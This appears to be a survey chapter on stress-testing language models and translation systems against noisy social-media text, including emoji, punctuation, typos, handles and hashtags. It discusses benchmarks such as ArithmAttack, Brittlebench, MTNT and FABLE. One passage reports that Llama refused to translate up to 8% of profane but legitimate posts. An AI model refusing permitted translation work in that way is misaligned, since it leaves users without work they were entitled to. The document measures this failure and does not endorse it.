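The flip rate is 8%, but 50 of the 80 changes match a change in how people read the post, provided that the model's new labels agree with people's new labels. The other 30 changes are unjustified, which is 3.2% of the 930 posts that people read the same way with the emoji as without it. The model also missed 20 of the 70 posts in which the emoji changed people's reading, and the flip rate does not count these misses. Two groups of people will disagree on some posts even without an emoji, so a third group should label the original posts again to measure how often that happens.

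Factual questions and arithmetic are easier to test because a change of tone doesn't change the correct answer, but some edits still need to be excluded. A French flag next to a question about which country won a match may give the answer away, and a dropped apostrophe can make it unclear whether the marbles in a word problem belong to one boy or several. Writing "2" for "to" is especially unsuitable in arithmetic, since "Sam gave 3 marbles 2 Ann" adds an extra number to the problem.

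## Added, repeated and missing punctuation

A tester can change a post's punctuation by inserting marks inside a sentence, repeating the mark at its end, removing marks, or surrounding the text with quotation marks or blank space. People on social media often type "!!!" or leave out the final full stop. They rarely insert semicolons throughout a sentence or wrap a message in five quotation marks, yet researchers have measured those two edits more thoroughly than repeated marks.

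Each edit changes the model's input differently. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer divides a short question into these pieces:

| Edit | Text | Pieces before merging |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is the gate open? | `Is\| the\| gate\| open\|?` |
| Mark inserted | Is the ; gate open? | `Is\| the\| ;\| gate\| open\|?` |
| End mark repeated | Is the gate open???? | `Is\| the\| gate\| open\|????` |
| Mark removed | Is the gate open | `Is\| the\| gate\| open` |
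| Quotation marks around the text | """""Is the gate open?""""" | `"""""\|Is\| the\| gate\| open\|?"""""` |

A punctuation mark inserted inside a word splits it, so "ga;te" becomes "ga", ";" and "te", while a mark between two words leaves both intact. Repeated marks stay together in one piece, which the tokenizer may encode as one token or several. Closing quotation marks next to a question mark also end up in the same piece as it, so the model may not receive its usual token for "?". If a text begins with "Is", adding five spaces at the start would change that word's token to " Is", because the last space joins the word.

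Adding a full stop can create a false sentence boundary, and removing one can hide a real one. "They lost my bag again no reply" could mean that the bag has gone missing twice or that the airline has twice failed to reply. Older programs often split text into sentences before analysing it. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, has no such step, but it can learn from its training text that a full stop usually ends a sentence.

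### What models store at punctuation marks

In each layer of a transformer, the numbers that represent a token take in information from the tokens before it. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the earlier text can be recovered from those numbers. They combined a token's numbers from all layers into one list, $e_i$, and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding words from that list alone. Their score for token $i$ is

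$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

A lower score means the token retains more of its context. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, while nouns had some of the highest.

A model might manage without the marks by storing the same information at a neighbouring word. To test this, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation from two benchmarks, MMLU and BABILong-4k. BABILong-4k scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of other text. In a separate run, GPT-4o removed only the punctuation marks and common function words it classified as safe to delete. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

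| Model | MMLU, all punctuation removed | MMLU, GPT-4o's deletions | BABILong, all punctuation removed | BABILong, GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.7 | −2.1 | −4.3 | −3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.2 | −3.1 | −5.1 | −6.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | −1.1 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.4 | −1.6 | −3.3 | −5.8 |

Removing punctuation lowered performance slightly on short exam questions and more on long texts. One possible reason is that it removes places where the model stores information. A simpler one is that, without full stops, each fact runs into the irrelevant text around it.

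GPT-4o deleted function words as well as punctuation, so its deletions don't show the effect of punctuation alone. On BABILong, Mistral and Qwen scored slightly lower after these deletions than after the removal of every function word and punctuation mark. GPT-4o may have deleted something important, or the small differences may be due to chance.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found that models differ greatly in how much they depend on punctuation. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, one layer at a time, they set the model's internal values at full stops and question marks to zero. They also tried keeping only those values and zeroing the rest. Punctuation is necessary at a layer if the first change ruins the answers,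 and sufficient if the second preserves them. It was both necessary and sufficient at five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

GPT-2's result may be due more to the question mark's position than to its being punctuation. A model of this type computes its answer at the last token, which in the example is the question mark. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was enough for high accuracy, but any other final character might have worked as well.

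### Marks scattered through arithmetic problems

*ArithmAttack* (Abedin, Qamar and colleagues, 2025) inserted full stops, commas, exclamation marks, question marks, semicolons and colons at random positions in arithmetic word problems. The number of marks was 10%, 30% or 50% of the number of words, so a 40-word problem received 4, 12 or 20 marks. Eight open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters worked step by step through about 1,320 school-level problems from GSM8K and 180 easier ones from MultiArith. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

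| Model | GSM8K, clean | 10% | 30% | 50% | MultiArith, clean | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 99.4 | 83.9 |
| Mathstral 7B | 77.6 | 75.5 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 96.1 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 95.0 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.8 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 93.9 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.1 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 97.2 | 83.9 |
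| Gemma 2 2B | 49.7 | 45.1 | 36.5 | 35.6 | 89.4 | 72.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | 23.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 10.1 | 37.2 | 12.8 |

Accuracy again hides many changed answers. Abedin and colleagues also report an attack success rate: of the problems a model first solved, the share it got wrong after the marks went in, averaged over the three noise levels. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K this was 12.5%, or 10.3% of all problems. Its accuracy fell by only 3.3 points on average. With $b$ for the percentage of problems that went from right to wrong and $c$ for the reverse,

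$$b \approx 0.125 \times 82.3 \approx 10.3, \qquad b - c \approx 3.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \approx 7.0$$

About 17% of the problems therefore switched between right and wrong, five times the drop in accuracy.

Abedin and colleagues conclude that noise did more damage on GSM8K than on MultiArith, and the attack success rates support this for every model except Zephyr. But at the 50% noise level, seven of the eight models lost more accuracy on MultiArith. A model that gets nearly every MultiArith problem right without noise has almost no wrong answers that could become right by luck, so almost nothing offsets its losses.

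Some of the changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation, since ArithmAttack has no second clean run for comparison. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) offer a partial check in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*. They applied the same noise to six models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on four mathematics benchmarks. They had each model answer every question 25 times and took majority votes among the answers. Voting evens out random variation, so a gap between clean and noisy questions that remains after voting probably comes from the noise.

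With single answers, punctuation noise lowered the models' accuracy by 5 to 15 points. With five votes, the loss at the 10% level became negligible for most model families, but heavier levels still lowered accuracy. Real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history lowered accuracy by about 8%, more than punctuation did at every number of votes. That ranking depends on how much of each kind of noise was added, because there is no common scale for comparing a few misspelled words with a semicolon after every second word.

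### True and false statements

Noise could make a model misuse knowledge it still has, or disturb the internal signals that separate true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training probes on ten models. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers at the last token of a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Its AUC is the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUC was at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements.

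The typo test made between one and five character changes. The punctuation test inserted a mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters. Haller and colleagues compared the AUC with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text of $N$ tokens is to the model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the actual tokens a typical probability of one in twenty. The AUC fell in proportion to the rise in perplexity for both typos and punctuation. The paper separates the two only in charts. Its numerical slopes also include translations and sentences in Yoda's word order, so they can't show whether a comma every ten characters does more harm than three typos.

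Two details of the method may exaggerate the damage from punctuation. The heaviest version inserts a mark every five characters, which often splits words. The researchers also chose the best layer for each probe on clean statements and used the same layer for the altered ones, so the signal may have been easier to read in another layer. They describe punctuation noise as unlikely in ordinary use and apply it mainly to make statements unfamiliar to the model.

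### Quotation marks and blank space in Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end and tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Brittlebench's six multiple-choice benchmarks are MMLU, GPQA, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The table gives the change in average accuracy across the six, in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning.

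| Model | Clean accuracy | Quotation marks | Spaces | Line breaks | Spaces around punctuation | Worst word-level edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | −1.87 | +1.46 | +1.00 | −0.19 | −6.49 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | −0.77 | +0.83 | −0.11 | −3.68 | −9.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | −4.64 | −5.41 | −1.97 | −0.11 | −7.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | −16.47 | +0.04 | −1.57 | −0.25 | −8.50 |
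| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | −7.17 | −3.88 | +0.43 | −0.02 | −9.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | −6.65 | −3.16 | +0.33 | +0.05 | −7.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | −10.51 | −6.31 | −8.10 | −0.15 | −7.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | −21.61 | −3.56 | −3.29 | −1.10 | −9.42 |

Quotation marks were the most harmful padding for every model except Qwen3 32B. They barely affected the two commercial models, whose scores fell far more under word-level edits. These results are averages, and losses varied widely between benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's worst padding loss runs from 0 to 10.91 points. The word-level edits were also severe, since each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos at the default setting.

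Llama 3.1 8B may have scored poorly because it failed to give usable answers rather than because it misunderstood the questions. It scored 21.87% with quotation marks and only 10.67% with worked examples in the prompt, while guessing among four options would get about 25%. Brittlebench counts an answer only if the model puts the letter between two tags, so many replies were probably in the wrong format.

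Adding spaces around existing punctuation barely changed any model's score except GPT-5's, which fell by 3.68 points. But GPT-5 also lost about 5 points when GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, while the other models lost little or nothing. Its loss from the added spaces may therefore not be specific to punctuation.

On GSM8K, where models write out a solution, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.05 to 20.47 but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 53.75 to 49.23. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, it lowered their scores by 6.5 and 10.8 points, respectively. However, three quotation marks in a row begin a string in Python, so quotation marks around a program can change what the code does.

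The finding that 99.8% of altered questions kept the necessary information does not cover padding, which Romanou and colleagues left out because it doesn't change the words of the question. The figure comes from 2,400 cases of typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 found five failures among them, which involved critical terms, such as a split "greater than".

### Difficult questions and unstable answers

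Brittlebench also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording of the prompt. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. The total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt wording}}$$

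Suppose a model sees ten versions of each of four questions. It answers the first two questions correctly in all ten versions, the third in five and the fourth in none. Its overall accuracy is 0.625, so the total variance is $0.625 \times 0.375 \approx 0.234$. Only the third question, with its mixed results, contributes to the prompt part, which is $(0.5 \times 0.5)/4 = 0.0625$. Dividing this by the total gives a brittleness score of about 27%. The chance that two randomly drawn versions of the same question differ in correctness is twice the prompt part, or 12.5%.

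Prompt wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. It accounted for more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and could not separate run-to-run variation from the effect of wording. Harsher perturbations would also raise the shares, so a share of 50% describes a model only under this set of edits.

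Unequal losses can change which model looks best. A single perturbation altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Rankings before and after adding quotation marks had a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.91 for adding spaces around punctuation, where 1 means an identical order. Two perturbations together usually did more harm than one. For Qwen3 8B on MMLU, some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45%, and the order of the edits affected the result.

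Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss caused by typos, deleted function words and extra spaces from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Romanou and colleagues did not repeat this test with quotation marks.

### When a mark changes the meaning

All these comparisons assume that the correct answer stays the same. Some marks determine the answer:

| Edit | Before | After | What changes |
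|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a decimal point | The bag costs $12.50 | The bag costs $1250 | the price |
| Remove a comma from a list | She packed chocolate, cake and tea | She packed chocolate cake and tea | three items become two |
| Insert an exclamation mark after a number | Add 5 and 3 | Add 5 ! and 3 | "5 !" can mean 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 |
| Remove a question mark | You found my bag? | You found my bag | a question becomes a statement |
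| Add exclamation marks | My bag is in Denver | My bag is in Denver!!! | a neutral post may become angry |

An automatic similarity score may miss such cases. Abedin and colleagues take their altered problems' 100% similarity scores as evidence that the meaning had not changed. But a score of 100% despite twenty added marks suggests that the scoring program ignores punctuation. If so, it would also give "12.50" and "12 50" a score of 100%.

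For numerical tasks, a tester can forbid edits next to digits and mathematical symbols, then extract the numbers from both versions and reject any pair whose numbers differ. Commas in lists are harder to protect by rule, because many other commas are optional. A person who sees only the altered text should answer the question, and the tester should drop the item if the answer no longer matches the original. The tester must also remove the dropped items from the clean set, or the two accuracies will be measured on different questions.

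In sentiment analysis, the right test for added exclamation marks depends on the post. "The crew was wonderful" should stay positive with "!!!" at the end, so an invariance test fits. If the model gives a score, a directional test can check that the post does not become less positive. Neutral posts with added exclamation marks need new human labels, as posts with added emoji do.

Repeated marks also need their own test, because neither Tran's stretching perturbation nor ArithmAttack isolates them. A tester could take posts that end in one exclamation mark, make versions that end in three and ten, and compare the labels for all three versions.

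## Real posts and mixed noise

The invented airline complaint has six noise patterns in one short post, and real posts often combine several too. Most of the experiments so far added one artificial pattern at a time to clean text. Whether their results apply to real posts depends on how closely the artificial noise resembles what people write, and on whether a model that handles each pattern separately also handles them together.

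### Reddit comments with professional translations

MTNT, a collection of noisy Reddit comments with translations, is a common test of how translation models handle real posts. Michel and Neubig built it in 2018 because earlier tests had relied on artificial errors. They gathered English comments from all over Reddit, and French and Japanese ones from selected communities, then filtered them:

1. They discarded comments that contained a link, came from a bot or were in another language.
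2. In English and French, they kept only comments with at least one word missing from a large collection of mostly edited text.
3. They trained a simple language model on that collection and kept comments with at least one line that the model rated as less likely than 99% of the collection.
4. They removed duplicates and extreme cases, such as pictures made of keyboard characters, and picked 15,000 comments per language at random.

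Professional translators then translated between English and each of the other two languages. For the test sets, Michel and Neubig checked the translations by hand and kept about 1,000 samples in each direction.

Besides 2.18 spelling errors per 100 tokens, the English test comments contain 0.56 grammar errors, 0.29 emoji and 0.24 swear words. The figures for news sentences are 0.19, zero and 0.03. The filter favours unusual text, so MTNT is probably noisier than Reddit as a whole. But it contains no links, because the first step excluded them, and Reddit users mention each other with "u/" instead of @. MTNT therefore provides almost no evidence about handles and links.

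Michel and Neubig trained a translation model on parliamentary debates and news commentary. From English to French, it scored 33.0 BLEU on online news discussions and 21.8 on MTNT, a set of Reddit comments. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation. After brief further training on other MTNT comments, the model scored 29.7 on MTNT. Much of the gap may therefore have come from Reddit vocabulary and style that were new to the model, although the extra training also exposed it to typical errors.

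The model's style was also a problem. When translating from French to English, it wrote "I do not" and "it is not" more often than the human translators did, and "I don't" and "it's" less often. An invariance test that adds contractions to the input would not detect this difference.

### Do typo tests predict results on real posts?

*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) tests four systems on both artificial errors and real posts. The systems are OPUS, a family of small models, most of them trained on a single language pair; NLLB, a Meta model that covers 202 languages; Tower, a large language model adapted for translation; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

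For the artificial test, they altered between 10% and 100% of the words in clean sentences, with one kind of typo at a time. They scored the translations with COMET, a program that compares a translation with the original and with a human translation. If $p$ is the share of altered words, they fitted a straight line to the loss:

$$\text{COMET}(p) - \text{COMET}(0) \approx s\,p$$

The slope $s$ estimates how many points a system would gain or lose if every word had a typo. The table gives the results for English to French.

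| System | Parameters | Clean score | Slope, swapped letters | Slope, missing letter | Slope, doubled letter | Slope, neighbouring key | Score on MTNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.2 billion | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 | 77.5 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 | 79.2 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 | 81.3 |

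The four systems score within about a point of each other on clean text, yet swapped letters harmed OPUS about sixteen times as much as GPT-3.5. None of the three open systems was specially trained to handle noise, and size doesn't fully explain the differences either. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters degraded about as slowly as the larger one, while M2M, another multilingual model of similar size, degraded nearly as much as OPUS.

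The order of the systems on MTNT broadly matches their order on typos. GPT-3.5's lead over OPUS grew from 1.1 points on clean text to 3.8 on MTNT. A rough calculation suggests how much of that growth could come from misspellings. If 2.18% of the words are misspelled and each misspelling does as much harm as a swap, GPT-3.5 should gain

$$0.0218 \times (71.0 - 4.5) \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

on OPUS. With doubled letters, the gain would be 1.0. Typos would then account for between a third and a half of the extra 2.7 points, leaving the rest to slang, emoji, unfamiliar topics and everything else that distinguishes Reddit from the clean sentences.

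MTNT can't settle the matter because it has no clean version of its comments. Peters and Martins wanted a corpus that paired each noisy original with a version cleaned by hand and a reference translation, but wrote that, to their knowledge, none existed. RoCS-MT, a set of English Reddit comments from 2023, appears to fit this description. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) explain in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* that its makers normalised each comment and then had the normalised version translated.

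Peters and Martins instead used MultiLexNorm, which pairs posts, mainly from Twitter, with hand-cleaned versions but has no reference translations. They translated both versions and scored the results with a program, QE, that estimates quality without a reference. Write $x_c$ for the clean post, and $y_c$ and $y_n$ for the translations of the clean and the noisy post. The loss due to noise is

$$\Delta\text{QE} = \text{QE}(x_c, y_c) - \text{QE}(x_c, y_n)$$

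Both translations are scored against the clean post, so a mistranslated abbreviation lowers the second score. In the 1,967 English posts, 6.9% of the words are noisy. Multiplying 0.069 by a system's slope for typos gives a predicted loss, which can be compared with the measured loss. The table shows this comparison for English to German, using neighbouring-key typos, the most harmful of the four kinds for every system.

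| System | Loss predicted from typos | Measured loss on real posts |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| NLLB | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The typo test correctly predicts that OPUS loses most and GPT-3.5 least. It predicts the size of the loss less reliably, and GPT-3.5 lost about twice as much as predicted, possibly because a model can often work out a typo from the remaining letters but has to know what "tbh" means. The two columns come from different scoring programs, so small differences between them mean little. The comparison covers only the spelling of words, so it can't show the effect of handles, links or hashtags.

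### Handles in translated tweets

More recently, Nishimwe and colleagues tested NLLB, Tower and two general chat models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on four collections of real posts. Many tweets in one collection, MMTC, begin with a list of handles. NLLB mostly kept the handles in its translations, while Llama and Gemma left them out and scored up to about 10 COMET points lower. When the prompt included instructions to preserve handles, Gemma's score rose by as much as 9 points and matched NLLB's.

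Gemma could therefore copy the handles but didn't by default. Whether that is an error depends on what the translation is for. Someone reading a translated argument needs to know who is being addressed, but someone counting complaints about delays doesn't.

The four collections agree on handles, but their translators followed different rules for several other patterns:

| Pattern | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
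|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles and links | copy | copy | copy | copy |
| Emoji | copy | copy | copy | copy |
| Hashtags | copy | copy | translate | translate if part of the sentence |
| Stretched words | normalise | stretch the translation | stretch the translation | stretch the translation |
| Repeated or missing punctuation | normalise | copy | copy | copy |

A translation that turns "soooo long" into the French for "so long" follows the rules of RoCS-MT but breaks those of the other three collections. Reference-based metrics such as COMET give higher scores to translations that match the human translators' style. Gemma's scores on RoCS-MT fell when the prompt contained the rules of any other collection. A model may therefore score low on real posts because its translations differ in style, even if they get the meaning right.

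Real posts also contain swearing and insults, which most artificial tests leave out. Without special instructions, Llama refused to translate 3% of the posts in PFSMB. With instructions that included preserving profanity, it refused up to 8% of the posts in PFSMB and MMTC. It also failed on some very short texts, such as a lone hashtag or user name. Adding typos to science questions would not reveal these failures.

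### FABLE's five kinds of noise

Translation scores are hard to convert into flip rates. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured flip rates directly, for single noise patterns and for a mixture of them. Their benchmark, FABLE, tests LLM judges that look for social bias in text.

Each item describes a situation, names two people and asks a question that may invite a stereotype. In one, two employees are working a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a free-form response to each item. A judge then decides whether the response supports the first person, the second person or neither. Ryu and colleagues treat "neither" as a neutral verdict and the choice of a person as a biased one. They combined 42 questions with every pair of 14 names:

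$$42 \times \binom{14}{2} = 42 \times 91 = 3{,}822 \text{ responses}$$

Noise was added to the responses at five intensities, from 0.1 to 1. The intensity is roughly the probability of altering each word or punctuation mark, so the same intensity changes more text in some conditions than in others.

| Condition | What it does | Words changed at intensity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | removes marks and may put the text in lower case | 16% |
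| Informal spelling | drops apostrophes, writes "u" for "you", stretches words, adds fillers such as "lol" | 25% |
| Colloquial | as informal spelling, but ends every sentence with a particle such as "lah" or "yaar" | 29% |
| Typos | swaps, deletes or replaces letters | 27% |
| Mixed | informal spelling, then typos, then punctuation | 47% |

The mixed condition applies informal spelling first because that step's word list only matches intact words. Once a typo has turned "you" into "yuo", the step can no longer replace it with "u". Apostrophes disappear at every intensity, so even the mildest version contains "dont". The punctuation condition never adds marks, although the informal one sometimes does. One printed example begins "Unfortunately, wee dont have anyy information".

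The four judges were Llama-3.1-8B (2024), Qwen3-8B (2025), and GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-12B (both 2026). Each judge's baseline was its own verdict on the clean response. The table gives the flip rates, in percent, at intensity 0.3, the level Ryu and colleagues consider closest to real text.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
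| Informal spelling | 10.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Colloquial | 12.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Typos | 10.7 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Mixed | 12.3 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Results vary much more between judges than between noise patterns. Under mixed noise, Llama changed nearly seven times as many verdicts as Gemma. A tester choosing a judge would learn more by trying another model than by trying another kind of typo.

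The mixture changed more verdicts than any one of its three kinds of noise, but only by 0.2 to 2 percentage points. Ryu and colleagues describe the harm from mixing as compounding, but the mixture changed far fewer verdicts than the sum of the three separate rates would suggest. For Llama, those rates add up to 25.6%, about twice the mixture's 12.3%. One likely reason is that the same ambiguous responses flip under several kinds of noise. Another is that later edits often hit words that earlier ones had already altered. The effect of this mixture is therefore larger than the results for single patterns suggest, but smaller than their sum.

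Part of GPT-5.4's rate may be ordinary run-to-run variation, which would help explain why the rate hardly changes, from 1.7% when noise alters 16% of the words to 2.1% when it alters 47%. The three open judges always chose the most probable token, which largely rules out such variation, but Ryu and colleagues report no second clean run for GPT-5.4 to measure it.

### Neutral verdicts that became biased

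The changed verdicts mostly went in one direction. With typos at intensity 0.3, Llama changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only two from biased to neutral. The last column of the table shows how mixed noise changed the share of responses rated biased, in percentage points.

| Judge | Typos: neutral to biased | Typos: biased to neutral | Mixed: neutral to biased | Mixed: biased to neutral | Change in share rated biased |
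|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 | +4.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 | −0.3 |

Using Llama to measure bias in noisy text would give a figure 7.5 points too high on this material, and averaging over more posts would not correct it. With GPT-5.4, the changes almost cancel out. The imbalance is smaller for more robust judges, and Ryu and colleagues found no judge or condition in which it was significantly reversed.

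Llama gave slightly more neutral than biased verdicts on clean text, but this can't explain the imbalance, because typos changed about 11% of its neutral verdicts and only 0.1% of its biased ones. Under mixed noise, changes to biased outnumbered changes to neutral in 41 of the 42 questions for Llama and 39 for Qwen, so a few odd questions don't explain the imbalance either. When Ryu and colleagues repeated Llama's mixed-noise test with three other random seeds, the number of changes to neutral rose from zero to three or four, against at least 253 changes to biased.

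Their explanation is that the judge must take in the whole response to reach a neutral verdict but can reach a biased one from a single surviving fragment. For example, a response may say that there is no information about Debra Reeves's stamina. If noise obscures "no information", her name still appears next to "stamina".

A simpler explanation may also fit Llama's results: the model may default to the second person when the text is hard to read. On clean text, it already chose the second person twice as often as the first, and under mixed noise 393 of its 471 changed verdicts (83%) moved to the second person. This explanation doesn't fit Qwen, which moved only 54% of its changed verdicts to the second person but still turned many more neutral verdicts into biased ones than the reverse. Ryu and colleagues suggest swapping the order of the two names as a control, which would help separate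 the explanations.

Calling these verdicts "biased" also overstates what the test measures. A changed verdict shows that the judge now classes the response as picking out a person. Ryu and colleagues didn't check whether that person is the one a stereotype would target. In most categories they couldn't have, because a name doesn't show who is disabled or poor. They report the most changes to a "biased" verdict for religion and disability and the fewest for gender, but these counts come mainly from Llama and Qwen.

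### How closely FABLE resembles real posts

Ryu and colleagues had a model write all of FABLE's text because people often disagree about what a real post implies, which would make the clean labels unreliable. They used only Llama's responses, since those were evenly divided between neutral and biased, while 89% of Gemma's were neutral and 98% of GPT's picked a person. They admit that this choice may have favoured unusually ambiguous responses, whose labels are probably easier for noise to change.

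Nobody checked whether each altered response kept its meaning. No rule is designed to replace content words, but a typo can turn one word into another, and missing punctuation can join two sentences. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be reasonable.

The noise at intensity 0.3 may also be heavier than in most posts. Ryu and colleagues base their choice on research in which about a quarter of the words in text messages departed from standard spelling. The mixed condition changes 47% of the words at intensity 0.3 and 21% at 0.1. In MultiLexNorm's English posts, only 6.9% of the words are noisy, although that count leaves out changes such as lost full stops. The imbalance still appears at intensity 0.1, where the four judges together changed 408 verdicts from neutral to biased under mixed noise and 47 from biased to neutral.

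FABLE adds no handles, links or hashtags, which accounted for most of Twitter's extra unlisted words in Baldwin and colleagues' count. Its mixture therefore resembles a hurried text message more than the airline complaint. FABLE also does not test whether a link would change more verdicts in a post full of typos than in a clean one.

### Taking the noise out of real posts

The different kinds of test material answer different questions:

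| Material | Example | What it can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | MTNT | how well a model handles text that people wrote | how much of its error comes from noise |
| Clean text with artificial noise | FABLE | the effect of a defined pattern at a chosen intensity | whether people write that way |
| Real posts with cleaned versions | MultiLexNorm, RoCS-MT | the combined effect of the noise that was removed | which pattern caused it |

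A tester can fill the last gap by removing the patterns from real posts one at a time. The airline complaint has six patterns that can each be present or absent, which gives $2^6 = 64$ versions. Fourteen are enough for a first look: the original, the fully cleaned post, six versions with one pattern removed, and six with only one pattern left.

Suppose the model labels the cleaned complaint "negative" and the original "neutral". If removing the link from the original restores "negative", but adding only the link to the cleaned complaint leaves it "negative", the link changes the label only in combination with other noise. A test that adds links to clean text would miss this. Over many posts, the tester can count how often each pattern changes the label alone and how often it does so only in combination with others.

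A program can remove most links and handles, but a person has to deal with misspelled words and with hashtags inside a sentence. Cleaning can also change a post's tone, so people should label the original and cleaned versions separately, as with inserted emoji. The tester should then exclude posts whose correct label has changed.

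## Cleaning the text and training on noise

A developer whose model fails a stress test can clean posts before the model reads them or train the model on noisy text. With a chat model, an easier option is to ask for the cleaning in the prompt. Either kind of cleaning may remove meaning along with the noise, and training on noise may make the model worse on clean text.

### One post, cleaned in three ways

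Here is another invented complaint:

> @JetBlue thx for the gr8 service 🙄 my bags is still in #Denver

Rule-based removal deletes every string that matches a pattern, such as anything that begins with @. Lexical normalization rewrites a text into standard spelling word by word, although one word may become two, or two become one. Grammar correction works on the whole sentence, so it can also fix verbs, word order and punctuation. On this post, the methods should produce roughly the following:

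| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Removal of handles, hashtags and emoji | thx for the gr8 service my bags is still in |
| Lexical normalization | @JetBlue thanks for the great service 🙄 my bags is still in #Denver |
| Grammar correction | @JetBlue Thanks for the great service 🙄. My bags are still in #Denver. |

Removal does the most damage here. Deleting the handle removes the airline's name, and deleting the hashtag cuts the post off before the location of the bags. Without the emoji, the opening sounds like sincere thanks, so a sentiment model could reasonably label the post "positive". A developer can avoid some of this by deleting only the # and keeping "Denver", swapping the handle for a placeholder, and replacing the emoji with a description such as "eye roll".

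As with placeholders, an invariance test that changes the text before cleaning cannot detect the lost information, because the model's input stays the same. In the earlier invented test, adding an emoji changed how people read 70 of 1,000 posts, and a model that never receives the emoji would miss all 70 changes. Testers should therefore also ask questions that depend on the deleted item, such as which airline lost the bags.

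### Restoring standard spelling

Lexical normalization can leave handles and emoji alone, but it sometimes changes words that were already correct, such as turning the company name "Lyft" into "lift". Researchers call this over-normalization. Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiLexNorm++*, use a score that penalizes it:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct changes} - \text{wrong changes}}{\text{words that needed changing}}$$

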